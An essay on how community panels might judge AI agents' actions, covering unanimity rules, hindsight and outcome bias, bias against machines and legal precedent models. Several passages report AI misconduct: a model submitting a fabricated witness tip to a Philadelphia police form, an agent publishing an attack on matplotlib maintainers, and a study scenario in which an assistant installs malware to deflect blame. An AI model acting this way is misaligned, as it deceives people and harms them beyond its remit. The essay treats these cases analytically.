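Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that requiring a unanimous verdict can make wrongful convictions more likely, even though it lets a single doubter prevent a conviction. Under this rule, a juror's vote affects the result only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that eleven other people can't all be mistaken, and so vote to convict as well. If many jurors reason like this, their unanimous vote is much weaker evidence of guilt than it appears.

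Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and each of twelve jurors forms a private impression that is right 80% of the time. The jurors want to convict only if they are at least 90% sure of guilt. If one juror doubts guilt but the other eleven vote honestly to convict, guilt is about a million times more likely than innocence, so the doubter should vote to convict too. But if every doubter always did so, the votes would reveal nothing. In the stable outcome, each doubter votes to convict about 58% of the time, which gives the following results.

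| Rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity (12 of 12) | 0.7% | 65% |
| Simple majority (7 of 12) | 0.4% | 2% |

Unanimity does worse on both counts. But in real trials, jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that can't agree usually produces a mistrial, after which the prosecutor can try again. Peter Coughlan added both features to the model in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) and found general conditions under which jurors do best to vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

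Experiments only partly support Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory. In *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, some people voted against their own impressions, but less often than the theory predicts. Requiring unanimity may even encourage honesty. In another laboratory experiment, people who had to agree unanimously told one another the truth more often and were more likely to reach the best decision, apparently because no one could leave the responsibility to others.

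The evidence doesn't settle which rule is best in general, but unanimity has a practical problem for judging agents' actions. Even if 90% of a community would condemn an action, the first vote of a random panel of twelve would be unanimous only 28% of the time. The other panels would have to persuade the dissenters or give up. Requiring nine votes out of twelve is more useful. Under that rule, a panel would condemn the same action about 97% of the time. If only 60% of the community opposed the action, a panel would condemn it about 23% of the time.

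How many votes to require depends on which mistake would do more harm. A simple majority may be enough for pausing an agent, but it makes sense to require nine or more votes before training on a verdict, because mistakes in training are harder to correct. But a high requirement lets more bad actions pass. If an action could do irreversible harm, it may be better to make the agent ask for approval whenever a substantial minority objects.

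### A label, a rating or a ranking

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein had found earlier, in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), that people agree far more on how bad an act was than on how much money to award for it. They asked 899 people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases, then combined their answers into simulated juries. These juries largely agreed on how outrageous the company's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards for the same behaviour varied widely.

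Two equally angry jurors can choose sums a hundred times apart, because a dollar scale has no upper limit and no labels to show whether severe punishment means $100,000 or $10 million. Panels would have the same trouble if organisers asked them how many days to suspend an agent or how large a training penalty to apply. Organisers should instead ask how bad the action was, using a short scale with a top, a bottom and labelled points, and convert the rating into a consequence by one fixed rule. The case for this is strong, although the experiments concerned companies that injured people, not AI agents.

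Ratings can also be inconsistent across cases. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) argues that people who judge one case at a time produce a pattern of judgements they would reject if they saw it whole. Someone who sees a single case compares it mostly with others of the same kind. A panel might call an agent's edit "very bad" because it is bad for an edit, and another might call a leaked address "fairly bad" because worse leaks exist. Anyone who saw the two verdicts together would want to rate the leak as worse.

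Ranking actions against one another reduces this problem, and developers already train models on comparisons between answers. But a ranking doesn't show which actions are acceptable, since the best of five may still be unacceptable and the worst may be harmless. Group rankings can also be circular, as Condorcet discovered. If one member ranks three actions A, B, C from worst to best, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three think A is worse than B, two think B is worse than C, and two think C is worse than A.

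Organisers could combine the methods by showing each panel a few reference cases of different kinds, asking where the new action falls among them, and then asking separately whether the action was acceptable. The research gives good reasons to expect this to make verdicts more consistent, but no one has tested it on agents' actions.

### Recording dissent and reasons

A unanimous verdict can hide considerable private disagreement. *A Jury of One*, which uses jurors' questionnaires from the same four courts as Eisenberg and colleagues, examines what jurors would have decided alone. A sizeable minority would have decided differently from their jury. If organisers record only the final verdict, a developer can't distinguish a panel that agreed from one whose dissenters gave way. There is little reason not to record every private vote, since it takes almost no effort and organisers don't have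 to publish names.

Criminal juries in the United States normally give no reasons for their verdicts, so research on them can't show whether explaining a verdict makes it better. Asking panel members for reasons takes time, and they may write down whatever sounds respectable. But a developer needs to know roughly what the panel objected to. A reasonable compromise is to have each member mark the steps in the log that mattered and add a sentence of explanation, without requiring the panel to agree on a joint opinion.

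Splitting a verdict into separate questions, as the matplotlib case seems to require, creates what legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox. Suppose an agent deserves a bad verdict only if a rule covered its action and the agent could have found that rule. Three panel members answer these two questions as follows.

| Member | Did a rule cover the action? | Could the agent have found it? | Bad verdict? |
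|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

Two of the three members think a rule covered the action, and two think the agent could have found the rule. These majority answers imply a verdict of "bad", but two of the three members oppose that verdict. No way of counting satisfies both majorities, so the organisers have to decide before the vote whether the separate questions or the overall verdict will prevail. For training, the separate answers are probably more useful, because the developer can see from them which part of the agent's conduct the members disagreed about. When the panel is deciding whether to block an agent, members would have good reason to complain about a verdict that most of them had voted against.

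## How known outcomes and views of machines distort verdicts

Even when a panel votes privately and records dissent, it can reach a bad verdict because its members usually know how the action turned out. They may know that files were lost or that a customer complained, which the agent didn't know when it acted. They also know that they are judging a machine, and people don't always judge machines as they judge one another.

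### Two kinds of error

Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Outcome bias leads them to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Suppose an agent merges two customer records that look like duplicates but belong to a father and son with the same name. A panel member with hindsight bias thinks the agent should have seen the mix-up coming. A member with outcome bias might accept that the chance of a mix-up was one in a thousand and still think worse of the decision than if the records had been duplicates.

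The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. In one of his experiments, people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of several possible endings. He told some of them which ending had occurred and asked them to answer as if they didn't know. They gave that ending a higher probability than people he hadn't told. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is modest but could easily tip a close vote.

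Baron and Hershey (1988) studied outcome bias separately in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by telling people the odds, so they didn't have to remember them. Twenty students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings were 0.7 points higher after a success.

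Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. A real panel sees only one version. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, therefore repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read a single version. When the patient or the physician had made the decision, the gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on the comparison. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 71% to 78% of the time, someone told that the operation succeeded would rate the decision higher than someone told that it failed, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

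People who said outcomes should not count also showed the bias, with a gap of 0.64, although that estimate is imprecise. A panel member's sincere promise to ignore the outcome is therefore little assurance that they will. The bias also extends beyond medicine. Lewis and Simmons (2020) call it pervasive and note that researchers have also found it in judgements about ethics.

Baron and Hershey suggested that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision. When the patient dies, the 8% risk stands out, even when people try to look at the decision afresh. Action logs could make this worse, because a model may list ten things that could go wrong before it acts, and a reader who knows which one did will read that item as a warning the model ignored.

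### The same flood, before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight changes findings of negligence. They used a standard legal formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause. In their story, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge. An operator could watch it through the winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. This would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%.

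The 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, heard nearly the same testimony, which left room for doubt. A dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired one recalled four or five cases in 40 years. Some students acted as a planning committee before the first winter, and only 24% of them chose to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57% of them found that the city should have hired one.

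The jurors also gave higher estimates of the risk. But among students who favoured the operator, jurors and planners gave similar averages, about 18% and 16%. Among those who didn't, both averaged about 7%. The students may have decided first and then picked a number above or below 10% to match. Asking panel members to estimate the odds is still useful, but it doesn't guarantee that they made the estimate before reaching a verdict.

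The study was small, the students didn't deliberate, and a trial may make people more inclined to blame than a planning meeting does. The study also doesn't show which group was wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, in which case the jurors could have been closer to the truth. Even so, an agent that made the choice most careful people would have made could expect a bad verdict once things went wrong.

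Professional judges do somewhat better, though not always. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, described a case to American magistrate judges and told them how the appeal had ended. The judges were more likely to say they would have predicted that ending. But when the same researchers later asked judges whether police had sufficient grounds for a search, knowing what the search had found barely affected their rulings. A detailed body of law governs that question, which may leave less room for the outcome to influence the answer, and community panels would have no such law at first.

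### What reduces the bias

Warnings are the easiest remedy and seem the least useful. In some of Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trials, the judge reminded jurors that hindsight is 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. With the warning, 56% of jurors found the city liable, compared with 58% without it. In the earlier research they review, neither urging people to try harder nor rewarding them for unbiased answers helped.

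Some earlier experiments reduced the bias by making people state reasons why a different outcome might have occurred, though none eliminated it. The mock judge only encouraged jurors to imagine alternatives, which may be why the instruction failed. Before accepting a vote, a voting form could require each member to write down two other ways the action might have ended. This takes a few minutes and is more likely to work than another paragraph of instructions.

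Hiding the outcome should work even better. Legal scholars have suggested splitting a trial so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn what happened, but jurors would guess from the trial itself that there had been an accident. Courts more often separate liability from damages. That can reduce findings of liability, but jurors still know that someone was hurt.

Panels that judge agents have an advantage over courts because their organisers can mix harmful actions with randomly chosen harmless ones and cut every log off just before the agent acts. Panelists then can't infer from a case's existence that something went wrong. A complaint would reveal this, so the organisers should replace the complainant's story with a description of who could be affected and what they stood to lose. The panel votes on the decision, then sees the outcome and votes on how to repair any damage.

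Organisers could also measure the bias by showing the outcome to a random half of the members. If 60% of the members who know the outcome condemn a type of action, compared with 30% of the others, knowing the outcome adds about 30 percentage points. A single panel of twelve is far too small for this comparison, but a few hundred votes on similar cases would be enough to detect a gap that large.

### When the outcome is evidence

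Hiding the outcome also hides some relevant information. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that an outcome can be evidence of how good a decision was and that courts have dealt with this inconsistently. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be evidence when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to conceal it. The students they tested had all the relevant facts, so the outcome told them nothing more about the quality of the decision.

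Suppose a log doesn't show whether an agent looked for a backup before it deleted a folder. In this invented example, half of all agents look. Agents that look destroy the only copy 1% of the time, and agents that don't look destroy it 10% of the time. If the agent did destroy the only copy, the chance that it never looked is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. But if the log shows that the agent looked and found a backup that later proved corrupt, the loss is no reason to think it was careless. A panel therefore has less need to know the outcome when the log is more complete.

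People can also learn about future risk from an outcome. Suppose Duluth's engineers think the annual chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, so their estimate is 10%. After a flood in the first winter, the higher figure becomes three times as likely as the lower one, and the estimate rises to 12.5%. The city should use the new estimate to plan for next winter, but a jury shouldn't apply it to last winter's decision. Similarly, a developer could make its agents more cautious after a new kind of harm without treating the first agent's action as wrong.

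### What happens if only the harmful cases are judged

Even an unbiased view of each case can add up to a bad training signal. Take an action that always brings a benefit of 2 and has a 1% chance of also causing a harm of 100. Its average value is

*2 − (0.01 × 100) = +1*

so it is worth doing. If agents take it 10,000 times, they produce benefits of 20,000 and do harm 100 times, at a cost of 10,000. The net gain is 10,000.

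Nobody complains about the 9,900 uses that went well. If a panel saw only the other 100 and judged them all wrong, an agent trained on its verdicts would learn never to take the action, and everyone would lose the net gain of 10,000.

Even if the panel judges all 10,000 uses, the problem remains if it labels each one by how it turned out. The table compares three kinds of feedback, first for the original action and then for an action whose rare harm is 1,000 instead of 100. An approval counts as +1 and a condemnation as −1.

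| Feedback | Average score if the harm is 100 | Average score if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only harmful uses, each labelled wrong | −1 | −1 |
| All uses, labelled by how they turned out | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| All uses, scored as benefit minus harm | +1 | −8 |

The second action does far more harm than good, but the labels can't distinguish it from the first because "wrong" counts the same whether the harm was 100 or 1,000. Labels on harmful uses alone would stop both actions, and outcome labels on all uses would encourage both. Only a penalty that matches the harm, applied across all uses, gives the right answer for both actions, even though it punishes bad luck. With this penalty, the first action scores −98 on each of its 100 unlucky uses and +2 on each of its 9,900 lucky ones.

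A panel does not have to judge all 10,000 uses either. Organisers could include every harmful use and one in 100 of the others, for a total of 199 cases. Without correction, the average score would be about −48. Counting each of the 99 harmless cases 100 times brings the average back to +1.

Yes-or-no labels can also work if the panel judges the decision rather than the result. A panel that knew the odds but not the outcome should call each of the 100 harmful uses acceptable, so even a sample made up entirely of disasters would do little damage. But panelists who have seen 100 disasters in a row will find it hard to believe that disasters happen only 1% of the time, so the file needs to state how often the action goes well.

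The arithmetic is limited in what it can justify because it adds up benefits and harms as if they fell on the same people. If the operator gets the benefit of 2 and a volunteer suffers the harm of 100, the volunteer has good reason to object to an action that is worth +1 overall. An affected community could reasonably refuse such a trade, or allow it only if the operator pays for the damage.

The threat of damages that led Shavell's restaurants to install sprinklers is a matched penalty of this kind. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the theory behind it assumes courts' errors are random. If hindsight pushes them in one direction, people will overspend on precautions. An overcautious agent would probably ask for permission at every step, until its users stopped reading the requests.

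### The Philadelphia tip

Luck had the opposite effect on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On the police page, it filled in the form for witnesses. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

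The police system marked the tip as spam, for reasons officials didn't explain, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said, in a statement carried by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators trying to find answers.

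Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sending sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That seems accurate for this tip, but it describes the outcome, and a panel would also have to decide whether the action was acceptable.

The tip was harmless because a spam filter caught it, and there is no sign that the model was counting on that. Suppose that nine out of ten such tips end up as spam and the tenth takes up 20 hours of detectives' time. Sending a tip then takes up two hours of their time on average, but a panel that judged by outcomes would excuse nine tips and condemn one. Sending the tip also had almost no benefit, since the task was made up and the model could have left the tip unsent. So the spam filter shouldn't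 soften the verdict on the model's action or the signal a developer trains on.

The filter is relevant to other decisions. No detective spent time on the tip, so Anthropic has less to put right. If the police could show that the filter reliably catches machine-written tips, the average harm from such tips would also be lower than it looks, but one unexplained catch is weak evidence of that.

Anthropic's own conduct needs a separate verdict. According to the company's report, quoted by ABC News, its instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a false witness statement is "destructive", and whoever wrote the instructions could have foreseen that random webpages would include forms that matter. The company was lucky too, because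 if the tip had reached a detective, the police might have spent those 81 days following it up. Fortune reports that Anthropic was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, so this action has affected a model's training without a community vote.

### Moral luck

Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1970s, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named the problem moral luck. In one of Nagel's examples, a lorry driver who neglected to have his brakes checked runs over a child. An equally careless driver meets no child and gets home safely. Almost everyone blames the first driver more, and he would blame himself more. But many people also believe that we can be blamed only for what we control, which would make the two drivers equally blameworthy.

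Some philosophers accept the second reaction and hold that killing a child is a worse thing to have done. Others attribute it to incomplete knowledge instead. We rarely know how careless a driver was, and an accident is some evidence of carelessness, much as the lost folder was evidence that an agent hadn't looked for a backup. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis suggested that punishing only those whose wrongdoing succeeds is like making all wrongdoers enter the same lottery. They face equal risks, so the practice may be less unfair than it looks. The matched penalties in the worked example are a lottery of this kind.

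A panel doesn't need to resolve the dispute if its verdict is for training. The developer wants to influence future decisions, and their odds don't depend on whether the last one was lucky. The dispute matters more when an operator is about to lose an account or pay compensation, because then someone has to bear the loss from bad luck.

### Do people judge machines by other standards?

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues gave Americans dozens of scenarios in which either a person or a machine took the same action. Participants tended to judge the humans by their intentions and the machines by the outcomes. If that holds for agents, outcome bias could be stronger on these panels than in the medical experiments, where the decision-makers were human. Reddit's verdicts on people, which often depend on what the poster meant to do, would also be a poor guide to how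 the same voters would judge an agent.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reviews several other experiments with mixed results. In one, 248 people read about car accidents and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially when the victim died. In another, 513 people blamed an AI less than a human or a company for a decision that led to harm. The researchers attributed this to people looking for a human to hold responsible after a bad outcome. People also seem to be less outraged by a machine that discriminates than by a person who does. No single correction for bias against machines could fit all these results.

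Blame also changes when a person and a machine share control. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) examined people's reactions to crashes in semi-automated cars. When only the driver or the car had made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both had, they blamed the driver more than the car. In a case like matplotlib's, where the agent published an attack and its operator failed to step in, a panel might focus on the operator and overlook a fault in the model that its developer could fix. This is another reason to ask about each of them separately.

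In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI tool had spotted the problem than if the tool had also missed it. Telling them how often the tool raised false alarms weakened the effect. The study concerned a doctor's conduct, not an agent's, but an agent's written doubts might have a similar effect. After an accident, an agent that had noted the risk and gone ahead would look worse than one that had never considered it. Panels should therefore learn how often the risks that agents note lead to no harm. Otherwise, developers may end up training agents not to write their doubts down.

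One agent's behaviour can also affect how people judge other agents. Manoli and colleagues had 720 people read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to blame the damage for its late work. Readers of that version thought worse of the assistant and of assistants like it, by similar amounts for humans and chatbots. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and the researchers asked about all AIs or all humans. Only the AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of its group as a whole.

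Some of this generalising is reasonable, because copies of one model have the same dispositions. One copy's behaviour is much better evidence about the other copies than one office worker's behaviour is about other office workers. But it is a mistake to hold MJ Rathbun's article against an agent that runs on another company's model under another operator's instructions. Organisers can make this mistake less likely by not giving a panel a notorious case just before an ordinary one.

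The description of the agent also matters. In the first experiment, people judged the unnamed chatbot less favorably than the human assistant, while in the second they judged Ezal the AI more favorably than Ezal the human. The experiments differed in several ways, so the name alone may not explain the reversal. The reversal is still a reason for case files to describe every agent in the same plain terms, without nicknames.

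Organisers could look for a double standard by telling half of a large panel that a human contributor took the action. If that half is more lenient, the community may have good reasons to be stricter with agents, for example because an agent can repeat an action thousands of times before anyone notices. A developer training an agent would need to know about the stricter standard. But if members can't give any such reason once they see the difference, the verdict may reflect a dislike of machines more than anything the agent did.

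## Using past verdicts as precedents for new actions

Even a fair and accurate panel can judge only a tiny share of what agents do, so its verdicts have to settle other cases too. In the earlier cost comparison, verdicts became cheaper than a written rule only when each settled more than 250 acts. How many acts a verdict settles depends on how tightly it constrains later decisions. Philosophers and logicians have closely studied how court decisions constrain later ones.

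The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that people don't normally think a past decision is a reason to decide the same way again, though it can matter if somebody relied on the first decision. Operators will rely on verdicts about agents, for example by restricting an agent after a panel condemns one of its emails.

### What a single verdict settles

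Suppose an agent that handles a company's correspondence sends an urgent email without asking its user. The email contains a customer's private data and goes to someone outside the company. A panel rules that sending it without asking was wrong, because of the private data. Legal logicians call facts that favour one side or the other "factors". This case has two factors against the agent (the private data and the outside recipient) and one in its favour (the urgency).

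The simplest account of precedent is the a fortiori model, from the Latin for "with stronger reason". If the first email was wrong, so is any email with at least as strong a case against it. A new email must get the same verdict if

*against(old) ⊆ against(new)* and *for(new) ⊆ for(old)*

where *against* and *for* are the sets of factors on each side, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. In other words, everything that counted against the agent the first time is present again, and the agent has no new excuse.

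The American philosopher John Horty developed another account, the reason model, which Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, compares with the first. It also uses the reason the panel gave. By condemning the email for its private data despite the urgency, the panel ranked private data above urgency, and later panels may not reverse that ranking. They must condemn a new email if

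*reason(old) ⊆ against(new)* and *for(new) ⊆ for(old)*

The second condition is the same as before. The first now requires only the private data, because the panel didn't cite the outside recipient.

| New email, sent without asking | A fortiori model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Private data, outside recipient, not urgent | Wrong | Wrong |
| Private data, outside recipient, long mailing list, urgent | Wrong | Wrong |
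| Private data, sent to a colleague, urgent | Open | Wrong |
| Private data, outside recipient, urgent, customer had consented | Open | A panel may excuse it, but only by citing the consent |
| No private data, outside recipient, urgent | Open | Open |

A verdict settles more cases when it comes with a stated reason. Suppose six factors can matter. Private data, an outside recipient and a long mailing list count against the agent, while urgency, the customer's consent and the user's approval of similar emails count in its favour. These factors can combine in 64 ways. The first verdict settles four of the combinations under the a fortiori model and eight under the reason model. If a second panel then excuses the email in the fourth row because the customer had consented, the totals rise to 12 and 24. Some combinations will be much more common than others, so these counts don't show what share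 of real emails the verdicts would settle.

If panel members agree on a verdict but not on the reason, the organisers can fall back on the a fortiori model, which needs only the facts and the verdict. It settles fewer cases, but the organisers don't have to attribute to the panel a reason that most members might reject.

### Distinguishing a verdict and narrowing it

Mullins imagines a court that let an airline turn away a passenger's crocodile because it was a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was on a leash or in a cage. Another passenger then wants to bring a dog, which is also restrained and poses a risk. Restraint alone can't justify a ruling for this passenger, because the first court gave the risk more weight. But the court can rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, a fact absent from the crocodile case. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. The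 crocodile decision stays in force, and the court adds that the dog's role as an assistance animal outweighs the risk. A panel does the same when it excuses the email because the customer had consented.

Both models take the list of factors as given, so they don't solve the problem Sunstein admitted in reasoning by analogy. Without an agreed list, a panel could avoid following a precedent by citing an irrelevant difference, such as the day of the week the new email was sent.

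Suppose a panel wants to excuse the urgent email to a colleague. The agent has no new excuse, but the panel could reread the first verdict as covering only private data that leaves the company. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The new reason must keep everything in the old one and can add only facts that were present in the first case, so the first email is still wrong. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, once avoided a doctrine that employers weren't liable when one employee injured another by rereading the older cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

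If later panels can do this freely, they can keep adding facts until the reason includes every factor against the agent. Mullins proves that the reason model then gives the same results as the a fortiori model, so the reasons panels state no longer constrain anyone. In the email example, the first verdict would again settle four combinations instead of eight. Mullins therefore treats such narrowing as a limited form of overruling rather than a way of distinguishing cases. A community could reasonably require a panel to say when it is narrowing an earlier verdict and explain why.

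One could instead treat "the recipient was a colleague" as a new fact in the agent's favour and distinguish the case in the usual way. That seems natural here, but the absence of an unfavourable fact doesn't always count in the agent's favour. Mullins notes that bribing the other company's employee counts against the defendant in a trade secrets dispute, but not bribing anyone doesn't help the defendant. Incomplete logs make this harder. If a log doesn't show whether the customer consented, a panel shouldn't assume that the customer didn't. It would be safer to record consent as unknown and look for more evidence.

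### Teaching machines norms case by case

Horty argued in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that we should think of courts as building a shared ranking of reasons, piece by piece and in many places, rather than writing and revising rules. He has since explored with Ilaria Canavotto and Eric Pacuit whether machines could acquire norms in the same way. Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues summarise Canavotto's talk on this work in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (2023), including a possible application to a robot childminder.

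In an invented example, one parent rules that a household robot was right to wake a sleeping child to give the child medicine. The other parent can later rule that the robot should have let the child sleep, but only by citing something new, such as a doctor's advice to let the child rest. Neither parent has to write a full list of priorities, and their decisions never contradict each other. A software project could build up its own ranking of priorities for agents in the same way. This is a proposal for how machines might learn norms, but it isn't evidence that they do so reliably.

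In practice, action logs don't contain factors. A log contains the text of an email, and someone has to decide whether a work phone number in it is private data before the ranking can apply. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend a version of the reason model that puts intermediate factors like this one between the basic facts and the final question. Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, had argued that intermediate factors play no part in how precedents constrain later decisions. They seem useful for agents, because a panel's ruling that a work phone number is private could serve as a precedent in disputes that don't involve email. A language model could label the factors in each log, but if it labels them wrongly, the wrong precedent will be applied even if the logic is followed correctly.

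### Case law grounding

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a simpler, three-step way for both people and a language model to use precedents.

1. **Retrieve similar cases.** Software turns the text of each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Select those that apply.** A person or a language model marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applying.
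3. **Derive the decision.** The most common decision among the selected precedents becomes the new decision. If there is a tie, the closest precedent among the tied decisions settles it. If none of the 15 seems to apply, the closest one still decides.

Suppose a moderator selects five precedents for a new comment, and three of them led to removal. The comment is then removed because the majority were, even if the moderator would have kept it. In Horty's model, the majority doesn't decide the outcome, and a single precedent can settle a case. Under the majority rule, three loosely similar cases can override two very similar ones, and nobody records the reasons for any of the decisions.

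The researchers recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities, who decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 crowd workers, who rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Each participant judged ten cases, using either precedents (past decisions) or written rules. For the Reddit comments, the rules were the community's published guidelines. A decision about a comment counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done, and a toxicity rating if it matched the rounded average from earlier raters with similar experience of toxic posts. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks. The table shows accuracy with precedents minus accuracy with written rules, in percentage points.

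| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus (comments) | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games (comments) | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AITA (comments) | 3.3, not significant | 10.6, not significant |
| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets (toxicity) | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had been targets of toxic posts (toxicity) | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These are large gains for such a simple method, but the samples were small. People judged only 10 comments from the Coronavirus community and 20 from Games. GPT-4 Turbo is out of date, and a current model might make better use of both rules and precedents. The AITA result concerns moderators' decisions to remove comments, not the forum's verdicts on posters.

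The gains in the other four groups appeared only when the precedents were binding. After selecting precedents, participants also gave their own decision, which didn't have to follow them. In those four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people using written rules, so reading 15 past cases apparently did little to change how people judged. This is likely because participants who were free to choose fell back on their own taste, while the binding decisions came from the record of the moderators or raters they were supposed to match. However, Chen and Zhang compared each version with the written rules and not directly with the other, which weakens this evidence.

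AITA showed the opposite pattern. Decisions there beat the rules by a significant 20.0 points when members were free to ignore the precedents, but not when the precedents were binding. Chen and Zhang suggest that AITA's moderators are lenient even in ambiguous cases, such as when they suspect a story is made up, which could reduce the difference between rules and precedents. That doesn't explain why members did well when they could ignore the precedents. A community would have to test both versions on its own decisions before choosing one.

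The researchers couldn't test free decisions with the language model because 15 cases didn't fit in one prompt, though current models could easily read them all. They also estimated how well people and the model would have done with fewer past cases by ignoring the more distant ones. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases in one toxicity group and five in Coronavirus, but in Games it was still improving at ten. Results were erratic with only one to three cases, so retrieving too many seems safer than retrieving too few.

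None of this work involved agents' actions. A Reddit comment is short and can mostly be understood on its own, while an agent's mistake may be one step out of 200, or may depend on something the log doesn't show. The study also treated past moderators' decisions as correct by definition. If moderators consistently made the same mistake, a method that copied it would score well. The results are good evidence that binding precedents can help people reproduce a group's past decisions, but not that those decisions should be followed.

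### Building a collection of cases in advance

Precedents can help only if some resemble the new case. The University of Washington team of Chen, Zhang and others, which Caputo later joined, proposed generating cases instead of waiting for disputes. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the process with questions people might ask a chatbot about the law.

The researchers began with 33 "seed" cases. In one, the owner of a free mobile game who sells users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should cover. In August 2023, 20 legal experts met online in six small workshops and discussed which facts should affect the kind of answer a chatbot gives. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether children play and what data it collects. GPT-4 then wrote variations that differed in one such fact. In one version the company's advertisers collect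 no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the company.

In the last step, members of the public judge five styles of answer to each case, from a warning that the question may break the chatbot's content policy to specific advice that cites laws. They rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate each answer is and how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask the same question. They can also correct variations that make no sense. On its website, the University of Washington team describes a pilot of the public ratings, with results still to come, and presents the cases as a supplement to written principles. The team also argues that the people an AI system affects should help decide its precedents.

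This method would suit agents' actions well. Organisers could take the email case, add or remove one factor at a time, and ask panels about the combinations that the first verdict leaves open. Generated cases have no outcome yet, so panel members couldn't be biased by one. But a made-up email also has no victims who could tell the panel about a harm the organisers didn't think of. Experts may also leave out facts that only insiders know. A specialist in AI asked about the matplotlib case would probably not think to vary whether the maintainers had saved the task for a beginner.

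A related project from the AI & Democracy Foundation, Case Law for AI, is exploring whether cases could be better than existing methods at connecting public deliberation with how developers align AI systems and how those systems work in use. The foundation is also interested in whether participants find judging cases a better experience. That seems plausible, since most people find it easier to discuss a particular email than a principle about privacy.

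### Misleading similarity and conflicting verdicts

Searching for precedents by text similarity can return a case that looks like the new one but differs in the fact that matters. For example, two logs of an agent deleting a folder may be nearly identical except for one line showing that a backup exists. A careful reader should catch this when selecting precedents. The search can also miss a relevant case, and the reader can't correct that error because they see only the cases the search returns. For example, posting a customer's address on a public web page raises the same issue as the private email, but the two logs may have little else in common.

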